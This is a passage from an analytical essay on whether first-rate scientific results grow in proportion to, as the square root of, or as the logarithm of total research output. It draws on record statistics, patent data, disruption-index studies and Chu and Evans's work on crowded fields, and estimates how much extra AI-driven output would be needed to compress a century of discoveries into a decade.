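Engineers use the best method available, so they may care less about the number of records than about how good the latest one is. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that for any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best of the first K is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. The best result is therefore typically near the level that one draw in K exceeds. That level depends on the tail of the distribution, or how quickly better results become rarer.

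With an exponential tail, each extra unit of quality makes a result rarer by the same factor, while with a power-law (Pareto) tail, each doubling of quality does. In the table's power-law row, a result twice as good is eight times as rare. The rows use different units, so only the growth along each row matters.

| Distribution of quality | Typical best of 1,000 | Typical best of 1 million | Typical best of 1 billion |
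|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with a maximum of 10 | 9.99 | 9.99999 | 9.99999999 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential tail | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Power-law tail | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

As the number of results increases, the quality of the best one levels off if quality has a maximum, grows as the logarithm of that number if the quality distribution has an exponential tail, and grows as a power of it if the tail follows a power law. Here the best result grows as the cube root, because a result twice as good is eight times as rare. If it were only four times as rare, the best result would grow as the square root.

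The number of records is the same in every row and rises by about seven with each thousandfold increase in draws. So a slow, steady rate of major findings is compatible with anything from stagnation to very fast progress, depending on how much each finding improves on the last.

### Patents as record results

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Kortum reports that research employment in the United States had risen sixfold in four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), explains this by treating patents as records. Each idea is a random draw, and an inventor gets a patent only if the idea beats every earlier patent for the same product. The number of patents per product then grows as the logarithm of all past research on it. If research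 grew about 4.5 percent a year, or sixfold in forty years, each product would get a new patent roughly every 22 years, however many researchers there were.

For productivity to grow by a steady percentage as well, each patent must improve on the last by the same percentage on average. Kortum proved that only a power-law tail has this property. With an exponential tail, each record beats the last by the same absolute amount, say one unit. One unit doubles a quality of 1 but adds only 5 percent to a quality of 20, so percentage growth would keep slowing under a constant flow of patents.

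Patenting may also have stayed flat because inventors began to patent a smaller fraction of their inventions. Kortum had concluded in earlier work that this must be part of the explanation, although surveys of research managers did not support it. He also left out foreign inventors, whose American patents were rising rapidly.

Jones argues that more recent figures count against a constant flow. American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019, when foreign inventors brought the total to 390,000. Legal reforms may have changed what a patent means, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which other economists had identified by their text as unlike earlier patents but related to later ones. The number of these per year rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. It changed little between 1950 and 1980, then increased eightfold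 from 1980 to 2002.

These figures are better evidence against a constant supply of important inventions than against the record model, because a patent can be new and influential without beating every earlier one. Jones also cites the growth of academic publications, at 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, but that measures total output, which is the number of draws in the record model, rather than the number of first-rate results.

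Jones's own model defines a draw differently, as a recipe that combines ingredients. Since a recipe can include or omit each ingredient, 30 ingredients allow about a billion recipes, and a thirty-first doubles the number. Doubling the draws adds about 0.7 records, so each new ingredient adds that many. If each paper supplies one new ingredient, record results are a constant share of papers, even though they still grow as the logarithm of the number of draws. Rescher's law follows from the record standard only if a paper is a single draw.

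One objection is that nobody can test a billion recipes. When the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations, his colleague George Akerlof remarked that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream". Jones replies that experts can discard such combinations quickly, as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. But an expert can safely reject every recipe containing both chicken and ice cream only if similar recipes have similar quality, in which case they are not independent draws. A million recipes that fail for the same reason are closer to one draw than to a million. Jones expects his result to hold if the similarity between recipes fades quickly, but leaves this case to future research.

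### When results build on one another

*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) examined 171 series of records from sport, games, biology and technology, including the tallest buildings and the fastest computers. A model of repeated independent draws from one fixed distribution matched almost none of them. Under that model, records should become rarer, but in technology they tended to arrive faster. In the men's 100 metres, someone broke the record every year from 2005 to 2009.

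The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because Berdahl and colleagues included only series with at least ten records. Independent draws take about 12,000 attempts to produce an average of ten records, so this rule probably excluded many series that would have fitted the model. But the rule cannot explain why technology records speed up.

The record model's least realistic assumption is that the draws are independent, since scientists start from what others have found. Suppose instead that each result's quality equals the previous one's plus a random step up or down. The chance that the nth result is a record is then about 1/√(πn), as *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (2011) reports from work by Majumdar and Ziff. Adding these chances over N results gives an expected total of about 1.13√N records, a square-root law.

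Wergen's review shows that if average quality instead rises by a fixed amount with every paper, records eventually become a constant share of papers. For the last column of the table, the distribution of quality has an exponential tail, and each paper raises the average by a hundredth of the usual margin between a new record and the old one.

| Papers | Records if papers are independent | Records if each paper is a random step from the last | Records if every paper raises average quality |
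|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 36 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 1,128 | about 10,000 |

All three laws appear under the same definition of first-rate, so the definition alone does not decide which law holds. The random steps are also unrealistic, because scientists who reach a dead end can return to the best earlier result. If each attempt from there has the same chance of improving on it, records are again a constant share of attempts.

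The source of the improvement also matters. If instruments get better by a fixed amount each year, however many papers scientists write, an exponentially growing field with an exponential tail produces records at a higher but still constant annual rate, so the logarithmic law still holds with a larger multiplier. The share of first-rate results stays constant only if the papers themselves cause the improvement. Kortum left such effects out for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant, and suggested that research successes might create general knowledge that improves later draws.

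Quality may also become more varied without improving on average. In that case, according to *Records in a changing world*, the number of records still grows as the logarithm of the number of draws if the quality distribution has a power-law tail. It grows as the square of that logarithm if the tail is exponential, and as a power of the number of draws if quality is bounded.

A discovery can also open a new field, where records come easily because there is little earlier work to beat. One field with 10,000 papers has 9.8 records on average, but ten fields with 1,000 papers each have 75 in total. If fields multiply as fast as papers, the average field stays the same size and records are a constant share of the literature. In Rescher's own figures, the number of physics specialties grew about this fast. But splitting a field into narrower specialties also produces more records, even if nobody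 discovers anything new. The extra records count as major findings only if the best result in a new field matters as much as the best in an old one, as might have been the case after molecular biology was founded. Kortum avoided this problem by assuming a fixed list of products.

### Easy problems first

Random draws also leave out the order in which scientists choose problems. Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* derives its logarithmic law from this order, without a rising bar for what counts as first-rate. It assumes that there are many one-off problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on the whole neither more nor less valuable to solve than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

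In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The first takes one unit of work and each later one takes 5 percent more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units. If researchers always solve the easiest remaining problem, 100 units of work solve 36 problems, 200 solve 49, 400 solve 62 and 800 solve 76. Each doubling of work solves 13 or 14 more problems.

Real researchers do not know exactly how hard each problem is, so Cotton-Barratt tried other orders of tackling them. If researchers knew everything and started with the problems that offered the most value for effort, returns would still be roughly logarithmic. If they knew nothing and worked on every problem equally, they would solve 16 problems with 200 units of work and 58 with 1,000. Returns would then diminish more slowly, with the pace of solutions falling by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units,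 compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the pace would fall by a factor of 1.9.

Cotton-Barratt suspects that this slower decline is an artefact. It occurs because researchers have fewer problems left to divide their effort among, whereas real fields often have more open questions as they grow. But his main argument also assumes a fixed list of problems, so this observation weakens it too. If research keeps adding easy questions, scientists don't have to move on to the hard ones so soon.

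The assumption that difficulty and value are unrelated is also doubtful. If value typically rises in proportion to difficulty, returns are roughly proportional to effort, as they are for instruments when each new level yields ten times as many discoveries.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, treats logarithmic returns as one case of a broader family. If the value of each extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, returns are logarithmic. If it falls more slowly, total returns grow as a power of spending. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy used such a power for the charity evaluator GiveWell, so that ten times the money does about four times as much good. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt still favoured his own assumption for the difficulty of important breakthroughs, but thought the reply's assumption might suit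 research funding better because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for.

His law is also about effort, whereas Rescher's is about papers. If each solved problem produced one paper, papers too would grow only as the logarithm of effort, and first-rate results could remain a constant share of them. Rescher's law follows only if harder problems take more papers as well as more work. This is plausible, since Tijssen and colleagues found that papers and university research spending have grown at about the same pace in recent decades.

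### More draws and better draws

Scientists can also get more first-rate results by improving each paper. Suppose quality has an exponential tail and averages 1. One paper in a thousand then scores above 6.9. If every paper becomes 20 percent better, those that would have scored at least 5.76 now pass this threshold, and the share that pass roughly triples to one in 316. At the one-in-a-million threshold, which is 13.8, the same improvement multiplies the share by ten. Without better papers, scientists would need to write roughly three times as many to get the same gain at the lower threshold, and ten times as many at the higher one.

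Falling quality has an even larger effect. If scientists wrote ten times as many papers but all of them were 20 percent worse, they would produce about 1.8 times as many results above the lower bar as they do now, and only a third as many above the higher one. These figures depend on the shape of the tail. With the power-law tail in the earlier table, a 20 percent improvement in quality multiplies the share of papers above any high bar by 1.7.

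Drug researchers can make far more draws than they once could, but the results have been disappointing. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite an estimate that new techniques multiplied the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 during the 1980s and 1990s. Automated screening also cut the cost of testing collections of molecules tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

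Their explanation depends on how well early tests predict which molecules will work in patients. They measure this by the correlation between test scores and clinical outcomes. In their simulations, a change of 0.1 in that correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules tested.

Suppose molecules' test scores and true quality both follow bell curves, and researchers pick the highest scorer. On average, its true quality is its score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The best of 1,000 molecules typically scores 3.1 standard deviations above average, so its expected quality is 1.55 if the correlation is 0.5 and 1.85 if it is 0.6. Researchers using the weaker test would have to screen about 9,500 molecules to reach 1.85. If the better test were used on 100,000 molecules, matching it with the weaker test would require screening 65 times as many.

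This shows only that worse tests could have cancelled the gains from faster screening. Regulators may also have become stricter, and researchers may have found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests that predict well are more likely to lead to effective treatments, which tend to reduce the need for further research on those diseases. Researchers are then left with the diseases for which they have only poor tests. Scannell and Singh (2025), in *The predictive validity crisis*, still consider the poor predictive value of early tests the core problem. If they are right, drug research became harder partly because scientists had less reliable ways of recognising a good candidate, however many they could test.

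## Historical counts of important work and the effect of crowded fields

Testing the three laws against history requires counting first-rate results at different dates by the same standard. In most existing counts, the standard changes as the field grows. Rescher's own evidence has this problem, and so do some recent citation studies.

### Prizes, textbooks and lists of specialties

In *Epistemology*, Rescher claims there is "much evidence" that first-rate discoveries have arrived at a steady pace. He cites the size of encyclopedias and general textbooks, the number of high honours (Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and honorary degrees), and the growing number of recognised branches of science.

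The number of Nobel Prizes can't show whether discovery is speeding up, because the rules allow at most one prize a year in each subject. Suppose physicists made one prize-worthy discovery in 1901, and the annual number doubled every thirty years. By 1991 they would have been making eight a year, and the committee would still have awarded one prize. Counting laureates hardly helps, since no more than three people may share a prize. Academies also decide how many members to elect, and universities decide how many honorary degrees to confer. If discovery were speeding up, more people would deserve an honour without having received one, and a count of honours would not include them.

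Students can read only so much in a year, so textbook authors cut old material to fit in the new, and a physics textbook might stay at 1,000 pages however much physicists discover. This limit also affects Rescher's seismological standard, which depends on the textbook. If a first-rate result is one that fills a chapter, and the book always has thirty chapters, only about thirty results can qualify at any one time. A finding that filled a chapter in 1900 may get a page today because the book has more results to cover.

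As Rescher observes in *Quality Retardation*, textbooks and prizes favour the big findings. But textbook authors and prize committees compare each finding with its rivals, so the quality bar has risen as the number of rivals has grown. In the model where each paper's quality is an independent random draw, the number of papers that rank among the thirty best when they appear grows as the logarithm of the total. Textbooks could therefore show the logarithmic growth Rescher expected even if discoveries above a fixed bar kept pace with the literature.

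The number of branches of science has no such limit, and it has not grown steadily. According to Rescher, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* divided physics into 9 branches and 20 further specialties, and an article in a 1960s edition covered more than 130 special topics, an average gain of about two a year. The National Science Foundation's register of physics specialties grew by seven or eight a year between 1954 and 1970. The two lists are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that growth accelerated. The number of main branches grew much more slowly, from 9 in 1911 to 12 in the 1974 *Britannica*. This fits Rescher's idea that higher levels grow more slowly, though the editors may have just wanted a short list of headings.

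Rescher also gives figures that allow a better test. He estimates that scientists had published about 10 million papers by the mid-1970s, and that over 80 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. Suppose these living scientists had written 80 percent of the papers. They would have made 80 percent of all first-rate discoveries if these are a constant share of output, 55 percent under the square-root law, and only 10 percent under the logarithmic law. A historian could compare these figures with a list of great discoveries, provided the list did not leave out recent work whose importance was still unclear.

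### Mathematics and physics in the nineteenth century

*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, by Wagner-Döbler, is the most direct historical test. It compares the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors. Its physics data came from the *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*, a large index of journal articles. A century is long enough to reveal a slow decline in returns that Cole and Meyer's twelve years of hiring data could have missed.

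He found that the higher the quality of the work, the more slowly its volume grew, as Rescher had predicted. The logarithm fitted both subjects except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better. This is evidence against a constant share, at least by the standard he used. It is weaker evidence for the logarithm over the square root, since each fits part of the record.

In a very small field, square-root and logarithmic growth are hard to tell apart. When a field grows from 5 people to 10, its square root rises by 41 percent and its logarithm by 43 percent. When it grows from 1,000 to 2,000, the square root again rises by 41 percent, but the logarithm by only 10 percent. Researchers keep founding new fields, so if young fields follow the square root and old ones the logarithm, science as a whole could do better than logarithmic returns as long as enough of its fields are young.

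Returns also varied a great deal from one period to another, whereas under the logarithmic law each 10 percent increase in the number of researchers should add the same number of first-rate contributors. Wagner-Döbler took this variation as a sign that science moves in cycles, but chance may explain part of it. If a field produces five first-rate people per decade on average, about one decade in four will have fewer than three or more than seven, even if nothing about the field has changed. With numbers this small, the law could describe a century fairly well and still be useless for predicting the next ten years.

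His finding that mathematics and physics behaved alike is hard to reconcile with Rescher's argument about the rising cost of instruments. Pure mathematicians in the nineteenth century did not need stronger magnets or lower temperatures. If their returns diminished as physicists' did, the cause, at least in mathematics, must have been something other than instruments. Mathematicians may have solved the easy problems first, or historians may have kept the list of great mathematicians short.

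Wagner-Döbler also found constant or increasing returns in mathematics for new formulas, theorems and axioms. He therefore suggested reading Rescher's principle as describing scientific "mass production", in which ordinary results multiply much faster than great ones. Rescher mentions an estimate of over 200,000 new theorems a year. Data from the same century of mathematics can therefore fit either a constant share of total output or its logarithm, depending on whether one counts theorems or first-rate mathematicians.

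One of Wagner-Döbler's notes, which refers to Rescher's 1978 book, compares a total of 2,286 with a select group of 90. The group's size falls between two of Rescher's levels of quality, the square root of the total (48) and the total to the power 0.75 (331). This seems to support his scale only because his levels have no multiplier. If a multiplier is allowed, a single pair of numbers is compatible with all three laws, since 90 is 3.9 percent of the total, 1.9 times its square root and 27 times its base-10 logarithm.

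Other researchers have studied the same question. Wagner-Döbler cites Kenneth May's 1968 article on the growth and quality of the mathematical literature, and Stuhlhofer's 1986 paper on whether the growth rate of knowledge depends on the level of quality considered. The bibliography of Rescher's *Epistemetrics* (2006) lists Bentley Glass's 1979 article on milestones in biology and *The Iron Law of Important Articles* (1991), by Holub, Tappeiner and Eberharter.

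Two biases can affect counts of milestones or important articles. A historian who wants a readable list may give each period a similar number of entries, whatever happened in it. Recent work is likely to be missing because its importance takes time to become clear. Both biases make discovery look steadier than it was, and so favour the logarithmic rule.

### Whether size itself slows a field

In Rescher's account, returns diminish because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, propose instead that scientists in a crowded field cannot pay enough attention to new ideas. Important papers may still appear, but too few people read them for the field to change.

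They describe two ways this could happen. In the first, reviewers and readers have too many papers to get through, so they judge each one by how it relates to famous work they already know. Authors respond by presenting their research as an extension of that work, and papers with stranger ideas are less likely to be published or read.

The second is competition among new ideas. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If sand falls one grain at a time, a grain occasionally sets off an avalanche across the whole pile. If it falls quickly, many small avalanches run into one another and none spreads far. Similarly, a new idea may need several years with few competitors for readers to pass it on.

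"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" tested for the effect of crowded fields using 90 million papers in 241 subjects and the 1.8 billion citations among them. The effect appeared in electrical and electronic engineering as the field grew.

| Papers per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
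| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most cited papers were also harder to displace in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most cited papers in one year with the same list a year later. The correlation between the rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in those with 100,000. Some of this difference is probably statistical. If the leading papers get about ten citations a year each, two or three extra are enough to reorder the list, but the same change hardly matters among papers with hundreds.

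In the largest fields, the most cited papers received as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent received about 17 percent fewer, and papers further down nearly a quarter fewer. Random variation does not explain this difference. New papers in large fields also had little chance of becoming highly cited unless they did so quickly. In 1980, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1 percent typically took nine years to do so in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000.

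Large fields also tend to be old, so age might be the real cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether a young field tries many directions until it settles on a few fruitful ideas, which then attract more researchers. Growth would then result from an established canon instead of causing one. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, and that even veteran scientists cited the famous papers more as their field grew. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out other causes.

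These citation patterns are consistent with all three laws. Even if a field's major discoveries doubled each time its papers did, researchers might still cite the same classics because they couldn't keep up with all the new work. But the results suggest that first-rate findings can be overlooked. If Chu and Evans are right about the cause, the recent AI-driven rise in submissions will make this more common.

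### The dispute over disruptive papers

Another group of researchers has tried to measure whether papers change the direction of their fields. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since 1945. They had analysed almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, rests on the idea that scientists stop citing older work once a new paper has replaced it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, give the formula as

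CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. Researchers usually count citations over five years. If F is 8, B is 2 and R is 10, the index is (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 10), or 0.3. The index runs from −1, when every later paper counted cites both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when every one cites the paper but none of its references.

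A paper with no listed references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no listed sources for later papers to cite. Holst and colleagues found that such papers affected the 2023 result. Park, Leahey and Funk had included 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in their averages, about 4 percent of the sample, but a fault in the plotting software had hidden them from the plots. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost vanished. They also checked 100 papers that scored 1 and had no references in SciSciNet, another large database, and found that 93 had references in the original document.

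Missing references could make the average score decline as databases improved. Suppose 20 percent of early papers have no recorded references and score 1, while the rest average 0.05. The overall average is 0.24. If only 4 percent of later papers have no recorded references and the rest still average 0.05, the overall average falls to 0.09 without any change in the science.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had relied on a poor database. About a fifth of the SciSciNet entries they could match to another database were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some children's books, and few of these entries would have had references to record. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had recorded references for 45 of them. Some papers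 without references are also important, such as Dennis Gabor's paper on holography, so removing them all could hide real breakthroughs.

Their better argument is that the decline remains without these papers. They excluded every paper with no references from the critics' database and found that average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also analyzed the Web of Science using the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for missing references, and found that the index fell by 0.082. That is nearly the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131.

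Removing papers with no references solves only part of the problem. The index also tends to be too high for papers with very few recorded references, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025). Longer reference lists cause another bias, according to *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023). When authors cite more sources, R grows and the index moves towards zero. In the earlier example, raising R from 10 to 50 lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, even if scientists use the paper as before.

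Some versions of the index leave out R. Park and colleagues found that one of these also declined in the real data but stayed flat when they randomly shuffled the citations. After random shuffling, a later paper will hardly ever cite both a given paper and one of its references, so B is close to zero and the score stays near 1 in every period. The flat line therefore does not show that a change in science caused the decline in the real data, though that decline still needs an explanation.

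*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their position. Their 2024 title called artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), is *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. The two sides' institutions still describe the outcome very differently. The critics' university states in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while INSEAD, where Park works, quotes him as saying that a large decline remains. Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* in October that the dispute was not fully resolved but that a compromise might be emerging. The most reasonable reading is that missing references exaggerated the decline first reported, but that some decline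 remains.

Park's group has also looked for support in other studies, and *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Many use the same index and overlapping databases, so they are not all independent. The studies that don't use citation data are more useful. They find declining disruptiveness in the wording of American patents, in car models and in Japanese woodblock prints, though in the prints it was stable within each school of artists. The paper also lists exceptions, including fetal surgery and AI research after 2014, where disruptiveness rose.

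It is also doubtful that disruptive papers are the important ones. Nobel-winning papers have an average disruption score of 0.131, while an obscure paper with one citation and a missing reference list scores 1. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore one another. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), Larrègue and Gingras object to a paper in *Science* that used the index to link an ageing scientific workforce with less innovation. Rescher's standard would also count a discovery that completes an existing theory, if scientists would have to rewrite the textbook without it. A paper reporting such a discovery could easily score below zero, because later authors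 would cite it together with earlier papers on the theory.

### The number of disruptive papers

Even with a perfect index, a falling average would fit both the square-root law and the logarithmic law, as a falling share does. The number of highly disruptive papers per year is more informative.

Wu and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Li and others that counted highly disruptive papers among 41 million published from 1965 to 2020. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50 percent to under 20 percent, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same throughout. If annual output grew by 5 percent a year, it rose nearly fifteenfold in that time. The number of highly disruptive papers would have risen just as much if their share had stayed constant, and about fourfold under the square-root law. Rescher predicted a stable number of first-rate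 results, and this finding is the best quantitative support for his law in recent work.

This support for Rescher's law depends on how missing references are handled, because papers recorded without references score 1 and count as highly disruptive. Suppose a database lists 1,000 highly disruptive papers for both 1965 and 2020, but 80 percent of the early ones and 20 percent of the later ones are included only because their references are missing. The true number then rises from 200 to 800, a fourfold increase that would fit the square-root law. If older records have more gaps, correcting them makes growth in disruptive work look faster and Rescher's law less likely.

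Chu and Evans also estimated what share of a field's papers would be in the top 5 percent for disruption across all fields and years. The share was 8.8 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6 percent at 10,000 and 0.6 percent at 100,000. The table converts these shares into papers per year and compares them with what each law would give, starting from the 88 papers a year in the smallest of these fields and assuming steady exponential growth.

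| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highly disruptive papers, from Chu and Evans** | 88 | 360 | 600 |
| Constant share | 88 | 880 | 8,800 |
| Square root | 88 | 278 | 880 |
| Logarithm | 88 | 88 | 88 |

The number rises about sevenfold as output rises a hundredfold. This is much slower than proportional growth, and closer to the square root of output than to its logarithm. Growth is slightly faster than the square root at first and much slower later. Wagner-Döbler similarly found that the square root fit only the early phases of mathematics and physics. The number of papers with any score above zero, a less selective group, grows faster, from about 490 to 13,000, so the number of higher-quality papers again grows more slowly.

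These figures are evidence against a constant share only if the index measures small and large fields the same way, which is uncertain. Fields were smaller in the past, when records were probably worse, so missing references may have inflated the first column. Longer reference lists may have reduced the last column. Both errors would make growth look too slow, so the true increase may be more than sevenfold. The figures also come from a curve fitted to many fields at different dates, not from following one field as it grew.

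Taken at face value, the table still shows more highly disruptive papers in larger fields. Chu and Evans argue that too many papers can slow fundamental progress, but their own estimates suggest diminishing returns rather than harm. The estimates also suggest that the way science is divided matters a great deal. One field with 100,000 papers a year would produce 600 highly disruptive ones, while ten separate fields with 10,000 each would produce 3,600. If crowding is the cause, scientists could gain a lot by working in smaller communities with their own journals and important papers. Renaming parts of a large field would not help if its members kept reading and citing the same famous work.

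## How much extra AI output each view would require

A constant share fits the historical counts least well, but the counts do not settle which law holds. The choice of law matters most when output rises sharply, as it would if AI did much of the research. To fit a century of first-rate results into a decade, researchers might need from 1.6 to more than 200 times the usual output, depending on the law and which century they want to match.

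### A century of results in ten years

Suppose the stock of papers has grown by 5 percent a year for the past century and would keep doing so without AI. Today's stock is then 1.05^100, or about 131, times the stock a century ago. If today's stock is 1, the stock a century ago was about 0.0076. To match the past century, the next ten years must add as many first-rate results as science gained while the stock grew from 0.0076 to 1.

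- On the constant-share view, the past century produced 1 − 0.0076 = 0.992 of all first-rate results so far. To add as many again, the stock must grow from 1 to 1.992, or about 2-fold.
- Under the square-root law, the gain was √1 − √0.0076 = 0.913. The square root of the stock must rise from 1 to 1.913, so the stock must grow to 1.913², or about 3.7-fold.
- Under the law of logarithmic returns, the gain depends only on the factor by which the stock grew, so it must grow 131-fold again.

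In an ordinary decade the stock grows to 1.05^10 = 1.629 times its current size, so scientists add 0.629 of today's stock. The last column of the table shows the required additions (0.992, 2.66 and 130.5) divided by 0.629. The numbers of papers assume a current stock of 80 million, roughly what scientists have published since 1963, so an ordinary decade would add about 50 million.

| | Growth of the stock | Papers needed in ten years | Multiple of an ordinary decade's output |
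|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 2-fold | 79 million | 1.6 |
| Square root | 3.7-fold | 213 million | 4.2 |
| Logarithm | 131-fold | 10.4 billion | 207 |

The constant-share figure is so low because, with exponential growth, much of the literature was published recently. Even without AI, 63 percent as many papers would be published in the next decade as in all earlier years combined.

The logarithmic multiple depends heavily on the stock's normal growth rate. At 4 percent a year it falls from 207 to 103, and at 5.5 percent it rises to 297. The constant-share multiple varies only between 2.0 and 1.4.

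Suppose instead that AI raises the decade's output tenfold, which increases the stock from 1 to 7.29. On the constant-share view, this yields ten times an ordinary decade's first-rate results. Under the square-root law, the gain is √7.29 − 1 = 1.70, compared with √1.629 − 1 = 0.276 in an ordinary decade, or 6.2 times as much. Under the logarithmic law, the gain is log 7.29 = 0.863, compared with log 1.629 = 0.212, or 4.1 times as much.

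Tenfold output would therefore be worth having even if Rescher was right, since ten years would yield about 41 years' worth of major findings. Getting a full century's worth in those ten years would take 207 times the ordinary output, roughly another twentyfold increase. All these figures assume that AI papers are as good on average as earlier ones, and a modest change in quality could matter more than a large change in the number of papers.

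### Which century to match

People who forecast a century of progress in a decade usually mean the next century's progress, not the past century's. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 if technology kept advancing at roughly the last century's rate, but all arriving within ten years.

If the target is the first-rate results that the next century would have brought without AI, all three laws require the same output. Without AI, the stock would grow to 131 times its present size in a hundred years. Under each law, the number of first-rate results depends only on the size of the stock, so getting those results early requires reaching that size early. This takes 207 times an ordinary decade's output.

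On the constant-share view, the next century would bring 131 times as many first-rate results as the past century, because the literature would have grown so much. Under the square-root law it would bring about 11 times as many, and under the logarithmic law the same number.

Another possible target is a hundred times the number of first-rate results expected next year. The table shows how much output each target needs, as a multiple of an ordinary decade's output.

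| Target for the next ten years | Constant share | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many results as in the past century | 1.6 | 4.2 | 207 |
| A hundred times next year's results | 8 | 18 | 207 |
| As many results as the next century would bring without AI | 207 | 207 | 207 |

The choice of target doesn't affect how much extra AI output is needed under Rescher's law. If first-rate results are instead a constant share of total output, the choice of target changes the amount needed as much as switching to Rescher's law would.

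### A burst that fades

Under Rescher's law, the gain from a sudden jump in output shrinks as the stock grows, because the pace of discovery depends on the stock's percentage growth. In the earlier example, output stayed flat after the jump. Suppose instead that AI multiplies annual output by ten overnight, and output then keeps growing by 5 percent a year. The table compares the pace of first-rate results with what it would have been without AI.

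| Years after the jump | Constant share | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

At first the stock grows ten times as fast as before. But the new papers soon make up most of the stock. In the long run the stock is ten times as large as it would have been and again grows by 5 percent a year. The pace of discovery then returns to normal under the logarithmic law, but stays about 3.2 times as high as normal under the square-root law and ten times as high on the constant-share view.

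The total benefit under Rescher's law is therefore limited. A stock ten times as large puts science 47 years ahead, because tenfold growth takes that long at 5 percent a year. Keeping up the higher output for a thousand years would not put science any further ahead. A permanent hundredfold increase would put it 94 years ahead.

To keep discovery at ten times its normal pace, the stock would have to grow by 63 percent every year, since 1.05^10 is 1.63. Annual output would be nearly 13 times the usual amount in the first year and about a thousand times today's by the tenth.

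MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the same problem in AI research. They write that most new technologies raise researchers' productivity only once. They give an example of a "flash of improvement that decelerates as soon as it begins", in which a first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, that generation improves its successor's performance only 1.5-fold, and so on.

### Whether research effort can keep growing

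Forecasters of rapid progress do not generally deny that returns diminish. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their model that easy discoveries run out and that researchers duplicate work. They assume that a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about thirtyfold.

In the model, technology improves by 1.25 percent a year while the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, the number of researchers must first jump 21.5-fold, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The number must then grow by 40 percent a year, or 29-fold over the decade, because each improvement makes the next one harder. The total increase is a little over 600-fold (21.5 × 29).

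These returns are much like Rescher's. Apart from duplication, each doubling of accumulated research improves technology by the same percentage, here about a third. If each such improvement counts as one unit of progress, progress grows as the logarithm of accumulated research.

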